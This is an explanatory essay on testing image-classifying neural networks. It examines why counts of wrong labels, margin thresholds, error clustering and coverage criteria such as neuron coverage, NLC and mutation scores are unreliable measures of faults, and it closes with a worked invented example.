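A margin threshold doesn't remove invalid images, since networks can classify meaningless patterns with near certainty. It may even select for images whose class has changed. If an edit has turned a 5 into a clear 1, a good network will classify it as a 1 by a wide margin, and a better network is likely to do so by a wider one. A wrong reference label has the same effect. The threshold can therefore discard real errors with narrow margins and keep confident, correct answers that the tester has wrongly recorded as failures.

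### Many failures, few faults

Suppose that every wrong label is a real error. The tester still doesn't know how many different weaknesses the errors reveal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, estimate the number of underlying faults by grouping similar errors. For images, their method has three steps:

1. A separate network, ResNet-50, turns each misclassified image into a list of numbers describing its visual features.
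2. A program shortens the lists while trying to keep similar images close together.
3. A clustering program finds dense groups, and each group counts as one fault.

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability*, Aghababaeyan (2024) also estimates faults by clustering, reasoning that network failures often come from complex interactions between inputs and learned features.

To check whether the groups reflected different causes of error, Zhang and colleagues retrained networks on 85 per cent of the images in one group. For handwritten digits, accuracy rose by an average of 67 percentage points on the rest of that group and by 21 points on the other groups. The difference suggests that the causes were not all the same, since a single cause should have produced similar gains. However, the 21-point gain suggests that the causes overlap, and the check covered only three groups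 per dataset.

They then compared 15 ways of choosing which images to test, including random selection. In one experiment, the images were handwritten digits, half of which attack programs had altered. One method, DSA, picks images that produce unusual activity inside the network compared with the training images. They averaged the results over test sets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 images.

| Selection method | Wrong labels | Groups of errors |
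|---|---|---|
| DSA | 125 | 6.75 |
| Random | 61.25 | 11.25 |

The average test set had 125 images, and the network mislabeled every image that DSA chose. Random selection found half as many errors, but those errors fell into more groups, probably because DSA kept choosing similar altered images.

Usually, though, more failures meant more faults, so a count of failures gives some indication of their variety. Across all 22 classification experiments, DSA was in the best statistical group for wrong labels in 21 and for error groups in 12. The exact numbers of error groups need caution. For one Android malware classifier, the paper reports an average of 0.25 wrong labels and 4.25 groups with random selection, which is impossible if the groups contain only wrong answers.

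The same experiments show why a test set with a high proportion of failures can't be used to estimate accuracy. The digit classifier correctly labelled 50 per cent of the full collection but none of the images that DSA selected. Across the classification experiments, accuracy on DSA's test sets differed from true accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points, compared with 2 points for random selection.

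### Search effort and the choice of seeds

A failure count also depends on how hard the tester searched. In the GIFTbench study, the autoencoder produced wrong labels from 4 of 99 handwritten digits with the small step and from all 99 with the large one. Both runs used the same classifier, seeds and limit of 250 search rounds.

Once a tool succeeds on nearly every seed, the number of wrong labels mostly reflects how many seeds it had. On CIFAR-10, the large step produced 39 wrong labels with the autoencoder, 69 with an older kind of generator called a GAN, and 87 with the diffusion model. Each count equals the number of usable seeds, so all three had a success rate of 100 per cent.

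The seeds also limit what testers can learn from the failures. Riccio and Tonella started only from 5s and pizzas, which was reasonable for comparing tools, but even 10,000 failures from those seeds would be little evidence of how the networks classify 8s or goldfish.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) used CIFAR-10 to measure how much the choice of seed images matters. They compared a network's average activity pattern on the full test set with its pattern on noisy copies of just 100 images. The difference was 0.00008 when the 100 images came from different parts of the test set, and 0.0114, more than 140 times as large, when they all came from one group of similar images. Thousands of noisy copies can therefore produce network activity similar to that of a varied test set if the originals are varied enough.

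### What adequacy criteria measure

Test adequacy criteria are meant to measure what the tests have exercised, whether or not the network failed. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four families.

Structural criteria look inside the network. Neuron coverage, the oldest, is

$$\frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\,\}\big|}{|N|}$$

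where *N* is the set of neurons, *T* is the test set and *t* is a threshold. The result depends heavily on *t*. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67 per cent at a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent at 0.75. A later version, *k*-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's output range into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach.

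Input-space criteria measure how varied or unusual the test images are. One of them, input distribution coverage, uses an autoencoder to reduce each image to a few features and counts which combinations of feature values appear in the tests. Suppose there are three features, each either low or high. Each of the three pairs of features has four combinations, so there are 12 to cover. A single image covers three of them. A thousand failures with the same feature values also cover only three, while four well-chosen images can cover all 12 even if the network classifies every one correctly.

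Boundary criteria measure how the test images are spread around the network's decision boundaries. If a search stops at the first wrong label, the failures it finds may score well on these criteria, but only for the pairs of classes that the search reached.

Mutation criteria use seeded faults. The tester makes many slightly damaged versions of a network, called mutants, by changing either the training program or the trained network itself. A test set "kills" a mutant if it reveals a difference from the original network, and the score is

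$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants made}}$$

Mutation testing comes closest to measuring whether the tests can find faults, but the mutants may not resemble the mistakes developers make. It also requires many extra networks.

ADEPT is a program that runs metrics from all four families through one interface. Kao and colleagues built it because many existing versions were hard to use. Some had no public code, and others relied on broken software packages. ADEPT makes it easier to compare how well the metrics predict faults, but the paper does not include that comparison.

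### Should failures raise coverage?

Neuron coverage became popular because it resembles code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. A 2025 survey of 89 papers by Guo, Tao and colleagues, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, describes the assumption behind it, that tests with higher coverage are more likely to uncover errors.

Harel-Canada and colleagues had already found strong evidence against that assumption. They added a term to two standard attacks to reward more even activity across neurons, which raised coverage. They then generated 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the attack's success rate, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make images less natural. A search that optimizes for both coverage and errors might find fewer errors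 for that reason alone, so the experiment is a better argument against using coverage as a search target than against measuring it afterwards. The researchers say they don't consider neuron coverage useless.

A more recent dispute concerns neural coverage, or NLC, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023. NLC measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. According to Kim and colleagues, Yuan's team judged coverage criteria partly by whether they scored a set of adversarial images that fool the network higher than the ordinary test set, and a smaller set of altered images that don't fool it lower than the ordinary test set.

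Kim and colleagues reject this ranking because coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. A test set made entirely of adversarial images may cause a failure with every image and still leave most ordinary inputs untested. They also argue that altered images can be useful even if the network still classifies them correctly, because they lie closer to the decision boundary, where a later version of the network might misclassify them.

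In one counterexample, the ordinary test set killed 44 of 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and a set of altered images with unchanged predictions killed 46. This two-mutant difference shows that the expected order doesn't always hold, but not that altered images are generally better tests.

Their other objection is that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If a neuron's outputs on two images are +10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors avoided this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Starting with +5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. On real test sets, shuffling the images changed the score by up to 10 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

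Kim and colleagues seem right about the main question, because a criterion that had to rise whenever the number of failures rose would add little to a count of failures. But their argument doesn't explain why a tester should want high coverage, and the 2020 results make that hard to assume. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing criteria by how they respond to test sets that reveal different numbers of real or seeded faults, but note that researchers still lack a comprehensive collection of real faults.

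### In defence of counting

A single valid image with an undisputed true class and a wrong label refutes the claim that a network always classifies such images correctly, which no coverage score can do. The tester doesn't need to know how many faults there are or how much of the input space remains untested. If a manufacturer promises that its system never reads a clear 5 as a 6, one clear 5 read as a 6 proves the promise false.

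If the manufacturer promises an accuracy rate of 99 per cent, a search that returns 500 errors doesn't contradict that claim, because the search was designed to find errors and discarded the correct answers.

Counts are also easy to obtain, and Maryam and colleagues call them a standard way to compare tools within a fixed budget. Two counts are reasonably comparable if the tools use the same network, seeds and search effort, and damage images to a similar extent. The last condition is the hardest to meet. In the house-number experiment with the large step, the diffusion model produced more wrong labels than the GAN, 95 against 83, but only 4 of its images were valid with the label preserved, compared with 15 for the GAN.

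### From 100 wrong labels to five faults

An invented example shows how many apparent failures each check can remove. A tool makes 100 images from photographs of house numbers, and the network gives every one a label different from its seed's. Two people examine each image and agree on what it shows. They find that 20 images are invalid and 32 now show the digit the network named instead of the seed's. The other 48 are real errors. The tester also records the true-class margins, measured against the seed's class, and sets δ at 0.5.

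| | Invalid | Digit changed | Real error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin below 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 30 | 46 |
| Margin of 0.5 or more | 12 | 24 | 18 | 54 |
| Total | 20 | 32 | 48 | 100 |

The tester then groups the real errors by cause:

| Stage | Images left |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 100 |
| Valid | 80 |
| Valid, label preserved | 48 |
| Valid, label preserved, margin of 0.5 or more | 18 |
| Distinct faults among those 18 | 5 |

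If the tester had applied the margin threshold without having anyone check the images, 54 failures would have remained, of which only 18 were real errors. The share of real errors would have fallen from 48 to 33 per cent, because most images whose digit had changed had large margins.

Suppose the five faults account for 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1 of the 18 images. More than half of the confident errors then come from one weakness, such as reading 5s with a closed lower curve as 6s. A clustering program that needs at least two similar images to form a group would report only three faults. The 30 narrow errors might reveal another four faults that never produce a large margin, and a tester who counts only confident failures would miss them.

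The order of the checks also affects how many judgements people have to make. Having two people judge all 100 images takes 200 judgements. Applying the margin threshold first reduces this to 108 and still finds the same 18 confident errors, but then nobody looks at the images with narrow margins.
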